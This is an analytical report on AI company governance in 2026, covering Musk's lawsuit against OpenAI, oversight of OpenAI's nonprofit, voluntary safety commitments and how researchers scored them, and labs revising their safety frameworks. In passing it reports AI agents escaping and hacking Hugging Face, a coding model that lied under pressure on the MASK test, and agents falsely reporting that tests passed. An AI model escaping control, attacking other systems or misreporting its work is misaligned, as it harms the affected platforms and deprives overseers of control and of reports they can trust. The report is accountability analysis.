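In 2024 Musk brought the lawsuit that came closest to testing whether OpenAI had broken its charitable duty. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI held the money for a particular public purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had betrayed that purpose and enriched themselves. As a donor, he had a route into court that an ordinary critic would not have had. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over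 the building and sells the Picassos. Musk testified that he had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it, which is hard to reconcile with his complaint that they should never have sought profit.

After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Elon Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She accepted the verdict when the jury delivered it on May 18, 2026, and confirmed her decision in a written order two days later.

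Fortune (2026) gives the time limit for suing as three years. The limit generally runs from when someone knows, or should know, that they have a claim. Musk's suit was therefore in time only if he had no reason to sue before 2021, but OpenAI had opened its for-profit arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019.

The jurors first had to decide whether Musk had brought his claim about the charitable trust too late. They found that he had, so they followed the verdict form's instructions and skipped the question of whether OpenAI had breached the trust. They did the same with his claim that the founders had enriched themselves. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had helped with any breach and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business were bad enough to bar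 him from a remedy. OpenAI won the case, but the verdict doesn't settle whether it kept to its mission.

Molo said that Musk would appeal. Musk could not do so immediately, because his antitrust and advertising claims were still before the same judge, and a party must usually wait until a court has decided the whole case. On May 19 he asked the judge to make the first part of the case final so that he could appeal at once. By mid-August she had not ruled on the request and Musk had not filed an appeal, according to Mondaq's Chinese-language article *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle all the claims together, including OpenAI's against Musk. If Musk appeals, he will have to persuade the court to overturn a finding about when he knew enough to sue, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings.

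Musk's deadline doesn't apply to the attorneys general. California law gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. The trial gave Bonta new evidence, and on May 6, before the jury began deliberating, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI wrote to ask him to revisit the deal. Its *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026) cites text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives, which the coalition thinks raise the question of whether Microsoft hand-picked OpenAI's board. It also argues that OpenAI may have withheld important facts from Bonta when it sought his approval, which, if true, would free him to withdraw his promise not to object. The coalition asked him for an independent valuation of the charity's assets and a fresh look at whether the board can oversee them.

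### The first year

Some of the best evidence on how the new structure works also comes from the trial, because Kolter had to answer questions under oath. He testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by lawyers from two AI safety advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, reported this testimony in its September 2026 review.

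The testimony is good evidence that the committee actually operates, but much weaker evidence that it can stand up to the company when a great deal of money is at stake. OpenAI hasn't said which models it delayed, for how long or why, so the delays could have lasted only days and could date from before the agreements. The lack of pushback isn't entirely reassuring either, because the committee may not have asked for anything that would have hurt the company.

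Kolter's committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them watch the company. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the deal, to run its grants and general operations. By September it still had no chief executive. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research because it was a "grantmaking organization" and the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research, so the remark is less damning than it sounds. But a committee that can stop a release needs someone independent of the people who want to release the model to interpret the test results. The agreement entitles the nonprofit to ask for such help free of charge, and the nonprofit's view prevails if the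 two boards disagree about what it reasonably needs.

On September 9 the nonprofit appointed to its board Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training method behind ChatGPT and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He doesn't sit on the company's board, so his appointment meets the requirement to add a director besides Kolter. It came about seven weeks before the deadline, and few people have a better claim to understand the risks, but the *OpenAI Report Card*, which grades the company's first year under the agreements, dismisses it as the bare minimum at the last minute. A stronger complaint is that nine of the nonprofit board's 11 members still sit on the company's board.

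The *Report Card* is evidently the work of EyesOnOpenAI. It refers to "our" May 2026 letter to Bonta and quotes a sentence that nearly matches the coalition's summary of the letter it sent him that month. The coalition campaigned against the deal from the start, which may have biased the report. For example, the *Report Card* accuses OpenAI of dismantling safety teams since it dropped safety from its mission, but its list of four teams covers about two years and begins with Superalignment, which OpenAI closed in May 2024.

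Its points about money are harder to dismiss. About two months after the agreements, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's business partners. The agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the board judge whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so the board can meet this requirement, read narrowly, even though several members have business reasons to want OpenAI to grow.

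Not For Private Gain checked each commitment and rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the resources for the nonprofit and the independent majority. Its evidence on the first is mainly that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence of poor security but reveals little about what the directors considered, because a company can be careless without its board having weighed safety against profit. For many of the other commitments, the lawyers could only presume that OpenAI had complied, since the contracts and the meetings with Bonta's office are private.

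The annual report would be the obvious place to fill these gaps. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and does not seem to have done so by early December, more than a month after the deal's first anniversary. The agreement sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what counts as a safety decision, when the committee has used its powers, and what OpenAI would do if the Charter's promise to help a rival applied. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit will keep its power to appoint directors after a stock market listing. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, two leaders of EyesOnOpenAI, have asked the federal securities regulator to step in before that listing (Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit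 status*).

The nonprofit has been more open about its grants. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on health, jobs, community support and preparing society for AI. That is only about 0.5% of its stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A private foundation would have to pay out about 5%, or $10 billion. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy explains, so it has no minimum payout.

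When California sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack, Bonta named the nonprofit as well as the company. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business. Those laws may be easier to use, because he doesn't have to show what the directors were thinking.

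Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general supervises its mission as Bonta and Jennings supervise OpenAI's. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, contrasts its structure, a public benefit corporation combined with a Long-Term Benefit Trust, with that of Google, an ordinary for-profit company that also promises to benefit humanity. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public, the trustees elect a majority of the board and may not directly hold Anthropic shares. This separates them from the business more clearly than OpenAI's nine shared directors are separated from theirs. On almost everything else, a company belonging to the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote through a single share, until that company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be changed by amendment. Lévesque concludes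 that all three companies end up resolving conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If Anthropic did so, its trustees could replace most of the board, but if they chose not to, the public would have no official to complain to.

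## Promises made to governments, and how they were scored

California and Delaware can enforce the promises OpenAI made when it restructured, but no official can enforce most of the promises AI companies make to governments. Since 2023 the leading labs have made three sets of voluntary commitments, mostly about testing their models, securing them and telling the public about them. Outsiders checking whether a company kept its commitments have mostly had to rely on what it chose to publish.

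### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presented them as a first step towards meeting the companies' "profound obligation to behave responsibly". Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September. Apple signed in July 2024, but Musk's xAI never did.

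The companies promised to let testers inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. They promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, guard their models against theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, research harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

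The July version of the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that let a company in second place keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. For the September signatories, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

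In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were more international than those of 2023 and included xAI, the French company Mistral, South Korea's Samsung and the Chinese lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in early 2025. The framework would contain the company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below a limit it had set itself. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, so that promise is easier to enforce through public embarrassment than most of the 2023 promises.

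The third set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six executives signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI.) Besides the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI and the president of OpenAI, the signatories included Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length. Each company should have four layers of control:

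1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use, particularly around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same things.
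4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16, counting Apple in 2024 | 16 | 6 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
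| Main promise | Test, secure and report on new models | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Set up four layers of control |
| Stated penalty | None | None | None |

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said of the companies that "they're really going to be policing each other". Rivals have the knowledge to judge one another, and a lab might gain customers if a competitor is disgraced. But they also share an interest in avoiding regulation, and a lab that exposes a competitor's weak controls invites questions about its own.

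The promise of an outside auditor goes further than the 2023 text, which asked only for outside testers. But the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a lab or what independence requires, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from strict rules on who may do them, but readers can confirm the gap from the Accord's text. OpenAI has admitted outside assessors since signing, but none of the four layers requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

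The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Until that happens, a company that breaks a promise risks only its reputation, and the damage depends on whether anyone notices.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept their 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 signatories.

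They first broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they collected what the company had published up to December 31, 2024. They ignored leaks, press reports and outsiders' analyses because they thought companies should be able to control their own scores by deciding what to publish. Two of the researchers then scored every pair separately. A company got 1 if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The two agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion.

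Disagreement on one score in four is high for a yes-or-no question. The researchers mainly blame the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the companies promised to work on "protecting children" without saying what would count, so the scorers had to write their own test.

A zero can mean that the company broke its promise, kept it without publishing any evidence, or published evidence that the researchers didn't find. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. They still think it fair to judge companies by their public record, because the companies had made high-profile promises and spoken in favour of transparency.

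### One commitment, from its text to its score

The third commitment concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes weights as the core intellectual property behind AI systems and mentions warnings from senior US officials that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models.

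Each of the commitment's three parts became an indicator. A company should limit access to the weights to "those whose job function requires it". It should run a "robust insider threat detection program" to watch for employees who might steal or leak the weights. And it should store and work with the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The researchers looked for evidence specific to model weights or AI systems, so a company got no credit for describing good cybersecurity in general.

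OpenAI earned two of the three points. It had described secure research environments that protect its weights and an internal service that controls who can access them, but the researchers found no evidence of an insider-threat programme. Anthropic also earned two. Its published safety policy indicated that it had an insider-risk programme, and it had described cybersecurity measures to protect weights. It missed the point for limiting access because its policy didn't specify that its access controls applied to weights. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection to other companies, but it scored zero because it hadn't made clear that it used such a programme for its own AI. Meta also scored zero, though it had less need to protect weights than the others because it publishes those of its Llama models for anyone to download.

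The 16 companies could have earned 48 points between them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two each, and Amazon and Google one each, for a total of eight points, or 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, or 11 points, which includes three that Palantir got by default in the full table of scores because, as far as the researchers knew, it didn't develop frontier models. The lower figure is better, since Palantir's default points don't show that it guards anything.

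The 17% average was the lowest of the eight, but it's weak evidence that the companies' security was bad, because companies have good reason not to publish details that could help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could have published something similar. They are probably right that a company can confirm it has an insider-threat programme without helping a spy. The score measures how much the companies had told the public, and their actual security could be much better or much worse.

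### What the scores can show

Across all eight commitments, OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. Apple came last with four points, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores add up to 256 of 480 points, a mean of 53%. The results of the paper's latest version give the same mean, but abstracts of different versions give 52% and 54%.

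Companies got some of those points by default. They averaged 92% on marking AI-made sound and images, far above any other category, largely because a company that made no such material got full marks. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way. Palantir got seven of its 14 by default, four for not making sound or images and three for having no weights to guard.

Other points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for reporting what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. But none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

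The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse, although the encryption on its platforms makes such abuse harder to detect. OpenAI got the same point for partnering with the same two organisations. The test did not cover how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager, the subject of the Raine family's lawsuit, so OpenAI's point was not evidence that its products were safe for children.

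It's harder still to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act on their promises before the cut-off, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. That seems likely, since the White House approached the leading labs first. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so there is no way to measure how much they improved.

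Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, suit each company's role in the industry, and require public reporting, for example within six months. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments beside what it has done about each one. The 2026 Accord followed little of this advice. It describes the same four layers for OpenAI and for Nvidia, which mostly sells chips, and leaves the companies to agree on standards at later meetings.

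### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, also grades companies that haven't promised anything. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

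Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager of Oxford University, then gave each company a grade from A+ to F in each domain. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades without disclosing who gave which grade. It converts letters to numbers on the scale that American universities use, where an A+ is 4.3, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

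| Company | Winter 2025 grade | July 2026 grade | July 2026 score | Information sharing | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | C- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | D- |
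| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The two overall grades aren't quite comparable. For July, the institute kept the existing 35 indicators and added two under current harms, one on how companies handle serious incidents and one on military use of their models. Reviewers also choose their own weights, so a change in their opinions could move a grade even if the company had changed nothing.

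Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, so its score may have dropped by only that much since the previous edition. The drops for xAI and DeepSeek were substantial. Both previously had a D, which starts at 1.0, so xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Its score of 1.32 was just above the 1.3 needed for a D+, so it would have ranked ahead of xAI and DeepSeek even if they had kept their Ds.

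The Index also provides a check on the Seoul promises. Z.ai signed in 2024, but in July 2026 the institute found that the company still had not published a safety framework. The institute told Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. The only consequence for either company was a bad grade, which DeepSeek also received without having signed.

### Why a much-criticised company can come first

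OpenAI had the highest score for the 2023 commitments, yet by November 2026 eleven US states had sued it. Timing is part of the explanation, since the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and most of the conduct in the lawsuits came later. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic led the 2026 Index even though the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children.

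Both exercises depend heavily on what companies disclose. Suppose Harbour and Kestrel, the hypothetical labs from earlier, each run ten safety tests on a new model. Harbour's model fails two and Kestrel's fails four, but Harbour publishes all its results and Kestrel publishes none. Harbour earns points for reporting its tests and its model's limitations, while Kestrel earns none. But Harbour also gets worse press, even though its model failed fewer tests, because journalists know only about Harbour's failures.

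In that case the scores rank the labs correctly. But if Kestrel runs its tests carelessly, passes them all, and publishes a polished 60-page report, it gets the same points as Harbour and better press coverage. Someone who reads only the published documents can't tell which lab was careful.

The Index is less exposed to this problem than the study of the 2023 commitments. Four of its indicators use benchmarks, which are standard tests that outsiders can run on the models, and the two new indicators concern events in the world. But ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, and several others grade the quality of written policies. The top three companies also each scored best on information sharing. The reviewers can't see into labs any better than other outsiders, except through a questionnaire that the institute sends to the companies.

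Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered that questionnaire, and they took the top five places. Answering probably raised their scores, because it gave the reviewers evidence they would otherwise have lacked and because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company took part. Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer. But a company that takes safety seriously may also be more willing to answer questions about it, so the ranking could still be roughly right.

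The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the July release that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". It also organised the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, and one of its indicators gives companies credit for endorsing that statement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights, since their customers can then build in whatever safety controls they need.

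Mistral's complaint has some merit for indicators about how a company controls its own service, but it doesn't explain why the reviewers also failed Mistral on governance. The institute's views probably affect the grades themselves more than the ranking of the companies. Someone who thinks AI might end humanity will harshly grade every company's plans for preventing that, and no company got better than a D+ for existential safety. A reviewer who thought the risk was remote might give all nine companies higher grades but would still have reason to rank Anthropic above xAI, which the institute said showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

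The institute hopes the grades will help by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that hardly any had wanted to take part at first. This is a modest sign of influence, and it comes from the man who runs the project. The evidence against him is stronger. According to the same edition, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause, and Anthropic still kept its C+.

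### The chemical industry's earlier experiment

The chemical industry made similar promises before AI companies did. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade, the main trade association of American chemical makers responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes covering areas such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Every member had to adopt the codes, but members assessed their own progress, and the programme had no explicit penalties for those that fell short.

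In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, had worked. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a US government record of the toxic chemicals that individual factories release. They weighted each factory's releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a factory of its size in the same line of business. The comparison showed how clean a company was relative to similar ones, and whether it was catching up or falling behind.

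The study found that dirtier companies were more likely to take part, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. It found no sign that the programme had sped up its members' progress.

An invented example shows why the comparison with non-members matters. Suppose a typical factory releases 100 units of pollution a year. Over five years, a member's factory goes from 130 units a year to 117, while a non-member's goes from 100 to 80. The member can truthfully announce that it has adopted every code and cut its pollution by 10%. It would do well in a scoring exercise based on what companies publish, even though the non-member cut its pollution by 20% without promising anything.

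The study can't prove that Responsible Care made companies worse, because companies chose whether to join the association, and those that did may have had older factories or other problems that slowed their progress. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that a public promise is enough by itself. King and Lenox's explanation is that without penalties, some companies can join for the good name and leave the effort to others.

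That temptation may be weaker for AI labs. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, most of them unknown to the public, so a dirty company could hide behind the group's reputation. Only six companies signed the Accord, and a serious failure at any of them would make headlines under its own name. But outsiders can't tell when a lab has skipped a test, whereas people living near a chemical plant can sometimes smell a leak.

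King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because Congress, also responding to Bhopal, passed a law in 1986 requiring factories to report their toxic releases, whether or not their owners had made any promises. Researchers have no comparable record for testing whether the Accord changes how labs behave.

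## Safety rules that companies rewrote

Four of the labs that promised safety frameworks at Seoul in 2024 have since faced disputes over them. xAI, Google and OpenAI each released a model and argued that the rule their critics cited didn't cover it, while Anthropic changed the disputed rule in its own framework.

### From threshold to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, it matched levels of ability with required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause if the protections weren't ready. Frameworks of this type work in four steps:

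1. The company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would make a model dangerous. One of Anthropic's is the ability to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon.
2. The company tests each new model against the threshold. It might ask one group of biology graduates to plan a difficult laboratory procedure using the internet, ask another group to use the internet and the model, and compare their plans.
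3. If the model crosses the threshold, the company must have a particular safeguard in place, such as filters that block questions about weapons.
4. If the safeguard isn't ready, the company holds the model back, or stops training it, until it is.

Suppose the graduates with only the internet get 20% of the steps right, and those who also have the model get 50%. The company has to decide whether that is significant help. If so, and the filters miss one dangerous question in a hundred, it also has to decide whether the filters are good enough. The company can make both decisions without any outsider's agreement, and billions of dollars in sales may depend on them.

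### Whether the rule covered the model

xAI had the clearest rule. In August 2025, six months after its Seoul deadline, it published a framework with a limit on lying. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test that asks a model a plain question to get its normal answer and then checks whether it contradicts that answer under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which scored 71.9%.

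xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, according to Brittney Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The defence is weak. Coding models increasingly work as agents, and Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater there. An agent that falsely reports that its program passed a test can do real damage. And if xAI meant to exempt coding models, it could have written that into a framework it had finished a week earlier. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have made it more truthful, or may have trained it until it passed, and the score alone can't show which.

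Google's rule calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

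A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model all along, so people used it for seven days without being able to read its evaluations. She may be right, but Google could still have followed the rule as she quotes it, which requires evaluations but doesn't say that Google must publish them immediately. Outsiders can't tell whether the further evaluations covered the dangers in the framework or only confirmed that the product worked.

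GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating should have brought in safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it conceded that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

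OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the misalignment safeguards were only for models that could also work by themselves over long periods, an ability that it has no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the wording was clear. Even on OpenAI's reading, the rule has a serious fault, because nobody can say when the company has to introduce safeguards that depend on something it can't reliably measure. OpenAI would have had a better case if it had amended the wording before the release.

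The framework had some effect that summer. In August, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability, the level above High, and paused some of its training and testing. The escape of its agents in July had given it another strong reason to pause. But OpenAI had never written safeguards for critical models, although it had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI hadn't revised the framework since April 2025, despite committing to review it every year, and was therefore improvising protections for Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

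### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other labs did.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are much more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company promised a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

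Anthropic must get an outsider to review a risk report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the risk for themselves. A model is highly capable if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. When no outside review is required, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they rely heavily on the argument that other labs' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve.

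Anthropic kept its pause promise for two situations, so news reports that it had dropped the promise were slightly too strong. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic can't. But it hasn't promised to stop if a single careless rival is level with it. A pause would require the greatest sacrifice in that situation, which is also the one that worried people who had relied on the promise.

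Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, when version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect. The new roadmap has produced at least one result. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that finds ways past its weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that it met this goal on October 6, after comparing the system with the outsiders' findings from April to September. Meeting the goal three months early is a good sign, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

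### The case for changing the rule

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". Futurism also quotes him as saying that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that the danger to society depends on every lab's models together, and that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful labs set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The head of Google DeepMind has also expressed doubt that one company could slow down without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

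The fullest defence came from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting. He had helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full time in January 2025. According to his *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), people at Anthropic generally understood that, under the old promise, the company's next safety levels would require it to protect its model weights from thieves backed by governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, and he thought some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity.

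He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Under the promise, if the people judging a model found that it had crossed one of the upper thresholds, Anthropic would have to stop, at great cost to the company and with little visible benefit to anyone else. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgement as a result. But a test is a poor one if a high result costs the company running it billions, however honest the company is.

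Supporters of the old promise hoped that a pause would at least alert governments. Karnofsky thinks it would more likely look like a false alarm, because a company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that had paused for those nine months would have had little evidence to show a sceptical government.

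Karnofsky thinks safety policies can be useful without the threat of a pause. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because dozens of decisions across the company had to serve one public goal. In his view, that goal worked because it was difficult but possible. He compares it to a five-kilometre race, where trying to beat your own best time makes you faster than trying to beat the world record.

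### What the critics answered

The discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, was mostly about trust. One commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that a policy the company can change whenever it likes is not a commitment, and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others did, it could have said so in 2023.

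Karnofsky replied that the idea always included an escape clause. METR's original proposal let a company continue if others were racing ahead, provided it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic had also reserved the right to revise its policy. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise. But when another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on it, he was surprised at how few specific examples anyone had given.

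Anthropic's chief executive has since written, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't say how many had the promise to pause in mind, but it was Anthropic's best-known practice. The company benefited from the promise for more than two years before deciding it was a mistake.

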